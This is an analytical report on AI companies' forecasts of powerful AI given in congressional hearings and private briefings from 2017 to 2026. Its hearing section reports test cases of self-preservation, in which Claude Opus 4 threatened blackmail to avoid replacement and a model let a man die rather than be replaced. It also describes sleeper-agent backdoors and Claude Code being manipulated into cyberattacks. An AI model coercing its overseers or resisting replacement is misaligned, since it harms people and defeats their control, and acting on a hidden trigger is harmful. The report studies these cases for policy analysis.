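- **Supply chain.** The United States should keep chipmaking equipment, chips and trained models away from hostile actors, and AI companies should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.
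- **Testing.** New models should have to pass safety tests during development and before release, with national security risks tested first.
- **Measurement.** Congress should fund research on how to test AI, because nobody yet knew how to find all of a model's dangerous behaviours before releasing it widely. He suggested that NIST oversee the work.

He conceded in the written version that strict tests might substantially slow AI development, and that this might be necessary. He left that out of his spoken remarks too.

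### What the senators took from it

The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had read the statements in advance and summarised them before any witness spoke. He said that several witnesses expected people to see "some of the biological, most severe dangers" in two years, or possibly less. His summary shortened the two to three years to two, and changed a substantial risk that AI would have a capability into dangers that people would see. Blumenthal wanted a new regulatory agency and argued that Congress had to act urgently, so the shorter and firmer version suited his case, though he may just have been condensing the statements.

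He made a similar leap later in the hearing, when he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". But Amodei had given no date for superhuman AI in his statement, and Bengio had just said that human-level AI could come "within a few years or decades". Russell had said only that many researchers saw AGI on the horizon.

Blumenthal called the witnesses' views "objective, fact-based". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, was more suspicious of the companies, and said he was confident that AI would be good for *them*. He asked Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, reported in the press as $300 million for at least 10% of the company, and Amodei agreed that this sounded broadly correct. Hawley worried that a few corporations would control the technology and use it to hold people's attention. In this exchange he did not suggest that Anthropic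 might also profit if people believed its claims about how fast AI was improving.

In the first round of questions, no senator asked Amodei how he had arrived at his estimate of two to three years. Blumenthal asked about election interference, Hawley about ownership, Amy Klobuchar about deepfakes and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. Both Democrats and Republicans did voice alarm at his biological warning, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

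### The House China committee, June 2025

The fullest public exchange about Anthropic's forecast date took place on 25 June 2025, before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified alongside Thomas Mahnken and Mark Beall. Mahnken ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. Beall, of the advocacy group the AI Policy Network, had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), does not show the witnesses taking an oath.

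Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened by playing news footage of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, then a clip from *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines have enslaved humanity. He said the film's rogue AI army was a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention. Many people would accept the first half of that definition, but nothing in the definition implies an army or a rebellion. He used the clip to bring up a planned bill, the AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to humans. He didn't say when he expected AGI or ask Clark for a forecast.

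Mahnken thought it "difficult, if not impossible, to predict" how the competition over AI would develop. Beall distinguished an ordinary commercial and military race with China from a race towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time. He said that nobody knew when AGI might arrive, but that people were talking about a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI "may be here sooner than anyone is prepared for". Beall was reporting the industry's opinion, which gave no date, and he offered no evidence of his own for it. If he was right about the consensus, it shows that people in the industry talk to each other and agree, which is weaker support than several groups reaching the same forecast independently. His practical request, which made sense without a date, was for Congress to set up a classified programme to measure whether AI systems could escape control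 or serve as weapons, so that members would have data to decide with.

In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark forecast that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He read the sentence aloud almost unchanged. The wording is unusually cautious, because even without "could", the word "buildable" would leave open whether anyone had built such AI by then. Clark prefaced the forecast with "I believe", so it was his own view rather than Anthropic's.

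He was also vaguer than Anthropic's March filing about what he was forecasting. He left out the filing's four properties of powerful AI, described it as "a major advancement beyond today's capabilities", and offered the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as a useful way to think about it. A good new model might count as a major advancement and still fall far short of a country of geniuses.

### The date under questioning

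Once members began asking questions, Clark gave several different versions of the forecast.

| Occasion | Clark's wording | Latest date it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared statement | "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" | None |
| To Darin LaHood, on a moratorium on state AI laws | "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive" | About the end of 2026 |
| To Seth Moulton, on letting states regulate | Very powerful systems will be built "in single-digit years" | 2034 |
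| To Jill Tokuda, on whether AI companies should pay for infrastructure | "if we are right, in several years" | Unclear |
| To Ro Khanna, on when safety tests should be ready | "powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027" | About March 2027 |
| Written answer of September 2025 | "the 2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge" | December 2027 |

The boldest forecast was Clark's answer to LaHood. Congress was debating whether to stop the states from regulating AI, and LaHood asked whether there was a middle ground. Clark replied that extremely powerful systems "are going to be built in the coming 18 months or so", and used this to argue for a federal framework built on transparency and security. He had dropped his earlier "could" and replaced "I" with "we", which made the statement sound like a firm forecast by the company.

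A few minutes later Clark told Moulton that the systems would come in "single-digit years", the vaguest version of the forecast given that morning. Taken literally, this allows for anything up to nine years. Clark can't have meant it as reassurance, because he went on to say how hard it was to convey how little time there was to act. He wanted a federal law, but thought that without one the country should keep the option of state rules. Within minutes of hearing the forecast, Moulton was using Clark's answer to try to influence his colleagues' votes on a bill at the end of that week.

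Tokuda reminded Clark that Amodei had suggested a "token tax", which would give the government a small share of language-model revenue to offset economic disruption. She asked whether companies like Anthropic should invest directly in the infrastructure they relied on. Clark said that Anthropic already worked closely with the communities where it built. He added that if truly powerful systems arrived, it would make sense to look afresh at the changes they were causing in society, and that this was a conversation to be ready for "in 3 or 4 years or so", in 2028 or 2029.

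This doesn't contradict the other dates, because Clark was talking about when society would have to deal with the effects, which may well lag behind the technology. But if a country of geniuses is running in early 2027, 2028 seems late to start discussing who pays for the disruption. Clark was more likely improvising than choosing dates to suit Anthropic, and he used whichever phrase conveyed "soon" well enough for the question in front of him. The date did move closer when Anthropic wanted Congress to act and further away when someone raised the company's own costs, but his answer to Moulton doesn't fit that pattern, since it was also a plea for urgency and had the loosest date of all.

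Khanna asked Clark what should follow from the forecast, and specifically whether some high-risk uses of AI should require a minimum of mandatory checks by a third party. Clark thought it was "too early", because government and industry first had to design and agree on the tests. When Khanna asked by when, Clark said ideally within a year, because powerful AI would arrive at the end of 2026 or early 2027.

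On that schedule the tests would have been ready in June 2026, and Congress would have had six to nine months to decide whether to make them compulsory, pass a law and bring it into force. Two years earlier Amodei had asked the Senate for tests that models would have to pass before release. Anthropic was now asking for less, even though the date when it expected the technology to arrive was much closer. It was strange for Clark to call a mandate "too early" when he expected the technology in 18 months, though he may have been right that a mandate is useless without good tests, and a stricter proposal might have had no chance in that Congress.

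Clark was similarly cautious about jobs. Khanna was worried about unemployment among young graduates and mentioned changes to the tax code and a public employment programme. Clark wanted to collect more data from AI companies first, about how people used their systems. When Khanna asked whether he had any other ideas, Clark repeated that data had to come first.

### Blackmail, sleeper agents and electricity

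The behaviour of existing models in experiments unsettled members most. Clark had described a test in which Anthropic put its newest model, Claude Opus 4, to work as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an executive was about to replace it. Other emails revealed that this executive was having an affair. In some runs Claude threatened to expose him. Clark said that models from every major AI company had behaved similarly in tests, and that nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world.

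Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked whether he should worry that his own computer could turn on him. Clark told him not to, because the companies did this kind of safety research and published it, increasingly in partnership with the government. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said it could, because Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents" had shown that a developer could train a model to seem harmless until it met a trigger word or phrase. He estimated that an Anthropic team would need a month to check one model for this. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

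Krishnamoorthi brought up a harsher experiment, in which an AI called Alex could let a man named Kyle die rather than be replaced by another model. He asked whether Alex had chosen to save itself, and Clark agreed that models sometimes did so in extreme test scenarios. Dusty Johnson, another Republican, suspected the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many members, and thought anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention.

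These experiments are evidence that companies can't yet fully control how their models behave. They have little bearing on whether powerful AI would arrive in 2027 or 2037, but a frightened listener may confuse the two questions. Clark himself called the blackmail "emblematic" of the risks of powerful AI.

An appendix to Clark's prepared statement gave some figures that bear on the speed of progress. Anthropic had asked several models to speed up the training of another AI model. Claude Sonnet 3.6, released in October 2024, achieved a median speedup of about 26%. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, achieved 200%, compared with 400% for an experienced human engineer. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, Anthropic's February 2025 model scored about 50 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. Clark used the figures to show that the Chinese company DeepSeek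 was about six months behind. He did not connect them to his date, although there would be reason to expect powerful AI early if AI systems could soon do much of the work of improving AI. The speedup figures cover only one kind of engineering task.

Clark mainly asked for stricter chip controls on China, more federal testing through CAISI, and faster adoption of AI by the government, especially the intelligence agencies. He also repeated Anthropic's figure of 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027, but varied in describing who the power was for. He wrote in his statement that the government needed to build it "to effectively position U.S. industry to lead". He told Ritchie Torres that the AI industry needed it, and Nathaniel Moran that it was for frontier AI. When Moran asked how to get it built, Clark suggested working backwards from the target and offered to discuss it in more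 detail privately.

### The written answers of September 2025

On 10 September, Clark (2025) answered written questions from Moulton and Haley Stevens in *Questions for the Record*, but neither had asked about timing. Tokuda had asked all the witnesses whether a state might lose control of its own advanced AI, but Clark's document has no reply to her.

Clark brought up the forecast himself, in an answer about loopholes in export controls. The administration had recently decided to license Nvidia's H20 chip for sale to China, and Clark was "very concerned". He wrote that large-scale exports would help China build and deploy advanced AI during "the 2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge". Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025.

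The case for the request depends heavily on the date. Chips sold in late 2025 would be running in Chinese data centres in 2026 and 2027, so those sales could be very damaging if the decisive systems emerge then. If powerful AI arrives in 2035, most of those chips will be obsolete, and Congress would need a different reason to block them. To weigh the risk against the lost sales, Congress would have needed to know how confident Anthropic was in its forecast window, but Clark gave no probability.

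The September answer also widened the window to two full calendar years. In June, Clark had mostly pointed to the few months around the end of 2026. He may have been rounding, since Anthropic's March filing had also said "late 2026 or 2027". But under the September wording, no one could call the forecast wrong before December 2027.

### Chhabra leaves out the year, December 2025

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified on 2 December 2025 before a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on East Asia and cybersecurity. In his *Statement for the Record* (Chhabra, 2025), he forecast that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration". Anthropic had used the same sentence on the first page of its filing to OSTP nine months earlier. Chhabra gave no calendar year, but elsewhere in the statement he wrote of capabilities to expect "in the next few years" and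 of changes that might take "just years, not decades".

By then late 2026 was only about a year away. Anthropic may have become less sure of that date, or Chhabra may have thought a deadline of January 2029 was enough for a hearing about China. The two forecasts are compatible, so omitting 2026 did not retract the earlier one. But a senator who had heard only Chhabra's forecast would have been given a latest arrival date about two years later than the one Clark gave LaHood.

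Chhabra wanted the senators to remember one point above all, that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. He asked for four things:

- tight controls on AI chips, including resistance to any sale of H200-class chips to China;
- stronger American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment;
- an end to Chinese companies' remote access to American computing power and frontier models;
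- voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, shared with allies.

He wrote that if progress continued "on its current trajectory", people would come to see relaxing chip controls as a mistake on the scale of admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

His best evidence was a hacking campaign that Anthropic had detected in September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had manipulated Claude Code into attacking about 30 organisations, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in only for strategic decisions. A real attack is more useful to a legislator than a forecast because investigators can examine it. This one also shows that AI can cause serious trouble well before it meets anyone's definition of powerful AI.

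### What members did not ask

Fourteen members of the House China committee questioned or addressed the witnesses in June 2025. None asked Clark why he expected powerful AI by early 2027, how likely he thought it was, or what would change his mind. None pointed out that his answers differed. Khanna came closest when he asked for a deadline for the tests. No one asked Mahnken about the date either, though he was sitting beside Clark and thought the course of the competition was nearly unpredictable.

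The format is partly to blame. The hearing lasted 100 minutes, each member had about five minutes, and most had their own subjects to cover, from clean energy to jobs in Ohio. Some members also deferred to the witnesses. Dunn said he was no expert, and seemed unsure whether the blackmailing model was ChatGPT or Claude. Johnson doubted Clark's claim that safety would not slow the industry, but added that he, unlike Clark, was not an expert.

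Ashley Hinson asked about conflicts of interest arising from the ties between Anthropic's staff and both the Biden administration and Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Clark answered that the company's goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on", and Hinson moved on to DeepSeek. She did not ask whether a company that sells AI to the government gains from telling officials that much more powerful AI is 18 months away.

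Members also had no rival forecast to compare with Clark's. Google sent no witness to that hearing or to the two Senate hearings of 2023, so members could not ask the company why Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years when Anthropic expected powerful AI in less than two.

Even so, the questions drew a firmer forecast from Clark, which a filing could not have done. His prepared sentence said that powerful AI "could be buildable", wording so careful that it could hardly turn out false. When Khanna asked about deadlines, Clark summed up what he had been telling the committee as "powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027". He apparently regarded the two statements as the same forecast, so the unscripted one is probably the better guide to what he believed.

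## What companies said in private calls, demonstrations and briefings

At public hearings, Amodei and Clark each offered to give members of Congress more detail in private. Evidence about such conversations comes from official announcements, company statements and what participants tell reporters. The clearest private forecast of AGI came in a phone call between Altman and Trump in January 2025. Most other accounts are about models that a company had already built, and the earliest is about a programme that China had supposedly started.

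### A Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", 2017

In the summer of 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". He said that OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than two years old, needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* (The New Yorker, April 2026).

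*OpenAI #16*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes their account of what happened next. The officials pressed Altman for evidence, and he answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at later meetings and once promised to send proof to an official, but he never sent any.

Farrow and Marantz also spoke to an official who had looked into the claim. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, quotes the official as saying, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Two retellings go further than this quote. Landymore wrote that the official concluded Altman had made it all up, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, wrote that intelligence agencies had found no evidence of the programme. The quote doesn't establish either claim, because Altman could have believed a rumour he used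 as a sales pitch, and one official doesn't speak for the agencies.

thezvi quotes Altman as replying that he "does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way". He disputes the wording but may still have said something close to it. China's government published a national AI strategy in July 2017 that aimed to lead the world by 2030, and Altman may have heard about that. But the strategy was far less than a crash programme to build AGI, and since it was public, he could have sent it to the officials who wanted evidence.

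OpenAI's leaders also considered other ways to get money from governments that year. According to the same investigation, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, proposed playing world powers against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Clark, who later gave Anthropic's forecast to the House China committee, was OpenAI's policy director at the time. He described the aim as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation would need to fund OpenAI. OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*.

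Clark has since co-founded a rival company. The investigation also draws on memos by Amodei and by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) points out that both have also founded competitors. The official who spoke of a sales pitch has no such obvious interest, so the China story is one of the harder parts of the article to dismiss.

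Altman's claim was about a rival and gave no date for AGI. Because it concerned an existing fact, the false-statements law would have applied if he had known it was untrue, but the published accounts don't show that he did. Intelligence officials were well placed to check the claim because finding out what China is building is part of their job, but they had no comparable way to check a forecast about OpenAI's own research.

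### The White House and Downing Street, May 2023

Technology executives had mostly tried to avoid legislators, but Altman asked to meet them. News Sniffer's *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*, a saved copy of a June 2023 New York Times article, describes how he invited lawmakers to impose sweeping rules on AI and took a similar message to 17 cities on four continents. In May 2023 company heads also met the leaders of two governments.

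On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman, Amodei, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella at the White House. President Joe Biden joined them briefly. According to the White House's summary, officials told the companies they were responsible for making their products safe before release, and the group discussed openness, testing and protection against attackers. The summary includes no forecasts.

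Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street on 24 May. His office said afterwards that they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Few people thought the chatbots of 2023 could threaten human existence, so the four men presumably talked about much more capable AI, but his office didn't say when any of them expected it. Six days later, all three executives signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

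The governments' announcements are good evidence of who attended, but they contain almost no evidence of what the executives said about timing. Amodei may well have given Harris or Sunak the same warning about the next two to three years that he gave the Senate in July, but their offices' summaries don't show whether he did.

### Strawberry, 2024

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI showed American national security officials a technique code-named Strawberry, meant to help its models with complex tasks such as mathematics problems that chatbots usually got wrong. The Information's *OpenAI Shows ‘Strawberry’ AI to the Feds and Uses It to Develop ‘Orion’* (2024) attributes this to one person with direct knowledge of the meetings. It is unclear which agencies took part.

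OpenAI released its first model built this way, o1-preview, that September, so the officials had seen something the public would get perhaps a couple of months later. An early look is useful to a security agency, which might want to know what criminals and foreign spies will soon be able to use. But it didn't show whether the same technique would lead to AGI in three years or fifteen. The officials would have needed a separate forecast from OpenAI for that.

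### Altman's call with Trump, January 2025

Altman told Trump in a 25-minute phone call shortly before the inauguration that the technology industry would achieve AGI during the new administration, according to a New York Times report carried by The Japan Times. He also said that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres across the United States, in order to reach AGI before Chinese competitors. The report's sources were three unnamed people familiar with the call.

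CNBC, which had its own source, reported on NBC Philadelphia's website that Altman and Trump had a lengthy conversation on the Friday before the inauguration, 17 January. This was presumably the same call. The source said they discussed AI's potential, and that Trump was especially animated about building it in America instead of having China develop it. This supports the New York Times account of the call's setting and subject, but the AGI forecast comes from the three sources, who may have heard about the call from someone else.

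Even so, Altman plausibly made the forecast, because he had just said nearly the same thing in his Bloomberg interview. The private version, as reported, left out the "probably" he had used in the interview. Altman may have dropped it to impress Trump, or the sources or reporters may have dropped it when summarising him. The paraphrase doesn't show which happened, or whether he told Trump what he meant by AGI.

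The date had obvious appeal for Trump because it meant he would be president when AGI arrived. Altman hadn't made it up for the call, but the Bloomberg interview also appeared after the election, so he may have had Trump in mind both times.

According to The New York Times, Altman presented a deal that the companies had already completed, and he did not ask for public money. He needed Trump's support for the announcement. The newspaper describes the call as preparation for an announcement that would outflank Elon Musk, who was close to Trump and was suing OpenAI. Trump hosted Altman at the White House the following week to launch the project, called Stargate. The forecast that the data centres would produce AGI before China did made a deal to build ordinary industrial buildings sound historic.

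### The briefing of 30 January 2025

Two days after the call, Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* (2025) reported that Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for US officials on 30 January. It also reported talk among AI developers that a leading company, "possibly OpenAI", would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" able to do complex human tasks. Axios gave the hypothetical example of an agent that, when told to build new payment software, would design, test and deliver a working product.

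Axios reported the super-agent rumour alongside Altman's briefing for officials, but didn't say that he would show them a super-agent. The Decoder then wrote that the presentation would "reportedly feature" super-agents. It also noted that OpenAI itself had announced the meeting, which was closed to the public, when it published its economic proposals earlier in the month.

Axios acknowledged that AI investors have reason to exaggerate small advances to raise valuations, and quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who complained of "vague AI hype" and said that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. But it also cited sources in the government and at AI companies who said that progress had recently exceeded the companies' projections. The government sources may not be independent confirmation, because officials could have learned about unreleased models from the companies themselves.

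On the day of the meeting, Axios (2025) reported that it brought together Altman, members of Congress and their staff, and representatives of the Trump administration. OpenAI announced there that its reasoning models would run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories could also use them. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, was also due to give an off-the-record demonstration of things the company planned to release by the end of March.

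Weil demonstrated Deep Research, a tool that searches the internet and writes a report with citations. According to a New York Times article carried by Deccan Herald, he asked it for a report on Albert Einstein for an imaginary Senate staff member preparing for Einstein's confirmation hearing as energy secretary. The tool described Einstein's background and personality and suggested five questions a senator could ask to judge whether he was right for the job.

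Weil told the officials that in five to 30 minutes the tool could do research that might take a person between 30 minutes and 30 days. That range refers to a person's working time, unlike the similar-sounding days or weeks in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which refer to how long the AI can work alone. A background report on one of the most written-about people in history would probably take a person closer to 30 minutes than to 30 days.

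OpenAI acknowledged that Deep Research might confuse rumours with authoritative information and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Weil argued that it could still help speed up American economic growth. Neither account of the meeting includes a date for AGI.

The public could buy Deep Research three days later with a $200-a-month subscription. Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, attended the two-hour event and found the preview "wholly unimpressive". He thought other laboratories had already demonstrated the technology, and in December Google had launched a tool with the same name and a similar purpose. People who had expected the super-agents described in the Axios report must have been disappointed, but that was only partly OpenAI's fault, because Altman had publicly told enthusiasts ten days before the event to cut their expectations a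 hundredfold.

Axios wrote that OpenAI had never before previewed new technology for US officials ahead of its release. That conflicts with The Information's report about Strawberry and is hard to reconcile with the tests that the US and UK AI safety institutes ran on o1 before its full release in December 2024. The claim is almost certainly wrong if it covers every kind of preview, but Axios may have meant that this was the first for a large political audience.

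### Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, 2026

By March 2026, Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials about Claude Mythos, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was telling them Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". The article doesn't name the officials or date any meetings. Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 April, citing Axios, that the warnings had started at least a month before, and that Anthropic had since confirmed briefing the government.

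Anthropic's forecast has a date, but it is about cyberattacks rather than AGI, and it would be difficult to score. If the chance of a large attack rose from 1% to 5%, Anthropic could fairly call one "much more likely", even though it probably still wouldn't happen. A source who had been at a briefing on the coming models told Axios only that a large attack "could" hit that year.

Anthropic had much better evidence for the dangers of Mythos than for its forecast of powerful AI in 2027, because Mythos already existed. Anthropic said that it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws. In April it started Project Glasswing to fix them with major cybersecurity companies, and decided not to release Mythos to the public. Its willingness to give up those sales suggests that it was not exaggerating the dangers, although it may also have benefited from the publicity.

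Fortune had also obtained an unpublished blog post in which Anthropic called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic wrote that the model "presages an upcoming wave" of others that would find weaknesses much faster than defenders could fix them. It was therefore preparing to tell the public roughly what it was telling officials. The private warnings gave the government a head start of some weeks, but there is little sign that their forecast was more alarming than the one Anthropic meant to publish.

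Not every agency could check the warnings for itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April, citing two sources, that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no access to the Mythos preview, while some other agencies were already using it. CISA is the main federal agency for protecting power plants, banks and other essential services against hackers, but its staff had to depend on Anthropic or others in government to know how dangerous the model was. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune he was most struck by how much everyone relied on the judgement of a few private actors who don't answer to the public.

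### OpenAI's briefings before Astra

OpenAI demonstrated its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in Washington on the day the CISA story appeared. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), about 50 federal cyber defenders attended, most of whom handle day-to-day security work. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. Vetted customers had been able to use the model since the previous week, and government applicants had to go through the same vetting. This was close to an ordinary product demonstration, because officials could apply to use the model and see what it did.

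Altman's visit to Washington in early June was mostly about policy. He met Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, as well as congressional leaders from both parties and Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders wanted the public to have a 50% share that would give it power over decisions about AI, and his team stressed afterwards that he and Altman had not agreed on his main points, Fortune (2026) reported.

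OpenAI announced its own requests before the meetings. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reports that Altman would oppose requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model, and would ask for more money for the Commerce Department's AI testing. In 2023, by contrast, he had asked the Senate to consider licensing powerful models.

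Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, Altman had what he called a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), he said that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. Without a list of the changes, it is hard to tell whether the officials had found a danger or negotiated over business terms. Later that month Altman planned to brief White House officials and legislators on OpenAI's upcoming models and their effect on work, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman to Brief White House on OpenAI Models’ Impact on Work*. A briefing on that subject would almost certainly include a forecast, but the report was published beforehand, so it doesn't show what he said.

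GPT-6 Astra came next and was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. At a G20 meeting of technology ministers in North Carolina on 2 September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. He said the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that the administration's framework can give officials up to 30 days with a model before release, and that the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework.

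Letting officials test a model informs them much better than describing it to them. They can try to make it break into a computer system, for example, and see for themselves whether it succeeds. But the review concerned Astra, and the reviewers could learn only indirectly about its successors by testing Astra. It is unknown what, if anything, OpenAI told them about those successors.

Altman talked publicly about what would come after Astra. He told Axios to "take our word for it" that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", and said the next generation would be "sobering for everybody", Axios (2026) reported. He was speaking to journalists at a summit full of ministers, so this should not be counted as a private briefing. It is also a weaker forecast than the one he reportedly gave Trump, because he named no capability and gave no date more specific than "soon".

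At the same summit, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the ministers a different message. He warned them against fear-driven talk about AI and said the worst outcome was to be left behind. Many of them nodded. Huang also profits if governments believe him, since they would need Nvidia's chips to keep up.

### Private, off the record or classified

| Meeting | What the company said or showed | What it wanted | How firm the evidence is | Secrecy |
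|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and US intelligence officials, from summer 2017 | China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in public funding | New Yorker investigation, with an unnamed official; Altman doesn't recall the wording | Private; classification unknown |
| Company heads with Harris, 4 May 2023 | No forecast in the official summary | Unknown | Firm on attendance, weak on content | Private |
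| Altman, Amodei and Hassabis with Sunak, 24 May 2023 | Discussed existential threats; no date in the official statement | Unknown | Firm on attendance, weak on content | Private |
| OpenAI and national security officials, summer 2024 | Demonstration of Strawberry | Unknown | One unnamed source | Private; classification unknown |
| Altman and Trump, 17 January 2025 | AGI within the presidential term | Support for the data-centre announcement, by inference | Three unnamed sources; close to his public statements | Private |
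| OpenAI's Washington briefing, 30 January 2025 | Demonstration of Deep Research | Government use of its models | Strong; detailed press accounts with named speakers | Closed, partly off the record |
| Anthropic and senior officials, by March 2026 | Large cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026" | Unknown | Unnamed sources; Anthropic confirmed that it briefed the government | Private; classification unknown |
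| OpenAI and about 50 federal cyber staff, 21 April 2026 | Demonstration of GPT-5.4-Cyber | Applications to use it | Fairly strong, though from one outlet | Private |
| Altman with Kratsios, Sanders and others, June 2026 | Unknown | No compulsory approval of models; more money for testing | Firm on attendance and on the requests OpenAI announced | Private |
| OpenAI and the administration, before September 2026 | Astra itself, for review | Unknown | Altman confirmed the review on the record | Unpublished framework; classification unknown |

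There is no good evidence that any of these meetings was classified. The most likely candidates are the 2017 and 2024 meetings with intelligence and national security officials, and perhaps some of the Mythos and Astra discussions. But people with security clearances also hold ordinary meetings, and a company's unreleased model is a trade secret, not a government secret. Officials would have had a reason to classify a meeting if, for example, they had told Anthropic which government systems Mythos could break into.

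Some of the gaps may eventually be filled, because journalists can request slides and emails from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. But agencies can withhold trade secrets and classified material, and the act doesn't cover Congress. Details of the January 2025 call are less likely to come out, because it took place three days before Trump took office, when the law that requires presidents to preserve their records did not yet apply to him.

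## What officials said about the companies' forecasts

Ben Buchanan and Jake Sullivan, who advised President Biden, and Dean Ball, who worked at OSTP under President Trump, have each said they took seriously the idea that very capable AI was close, but none of them adopted Anthropic's date of late 2026 or early 2027. Although none of the three companies' dates had passed by September 2025, two of Trump's advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were saying by then that events had refuted predictions of a rapid advance to AGI.

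### Reasons for believing

Buchanan, who had been Biden's AI adviser, came closest to accepting the forecast. In March 2025, the same month the three companies wrote to OSTP, he discussed it with Ezra Klein of The New York Times in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*. He said the Biden administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming". He said it would not arrive while they were in office, so the next team would have to deal with it for the sake of national security and the economy.

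Klein spoke of a technology arriving in two to three years, the same range Amodei had given in Davos in January. Buchanan disliked the term AGI but thought systems fitting it would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. He knew that some people considered this corporate hype, but said the trends had looked clear to him in the White House, when he had no company to promote.

A trend is a better reason for belief than a company's word, because officials can test each new model and compare it with the last one. But the trend shows only that models are improving quickly. Predicting a date also requires estimating how much further they have to improve, and the companies' own leaders gave timelines that differed by several years. Buchanan also had an interest in the forecasts, since his administration's preparations look more farsighted if the technology arrives when predicted.

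Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who testified beside Clark in June 2025, relied on the companies more openly. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, he warned that no army could defeat a superintelligence that had escaped human control. He attributed this assessment to some of the best scientists and to "each and every one of the leaders" of America's frontier labs.

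The leaders' agreement is weaker evidence than Beall made it sound. They agreed that AI far more capable than today's was possible and dangerous, but their dates for AGI or powerful AI ran from late 2026 to 2035. They were also all raising money to build such AI. Beall himself told the House China committee that nobody knew when AGI might arrive.

### Sullivan's planning assumption

In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Biden's national security adviser listed three things that set AI apart from earlier technologies such as electricity and nuclear weapons, starting with its speed. In January 2025, with three days left in the job, Sullivan told Axios that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe. Axios also reported his view that AI progress routinely exceeded projections.

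That summer Sullivan gave a more careful account on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked how "AGI-pilled" he was, meaning how convinced he was that AGI was near. Sullivan said governments had to treat powerful AI within the next couple of years as a "distinct possibility". He did not think it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very clever people disagreed about how many obstacles remained.

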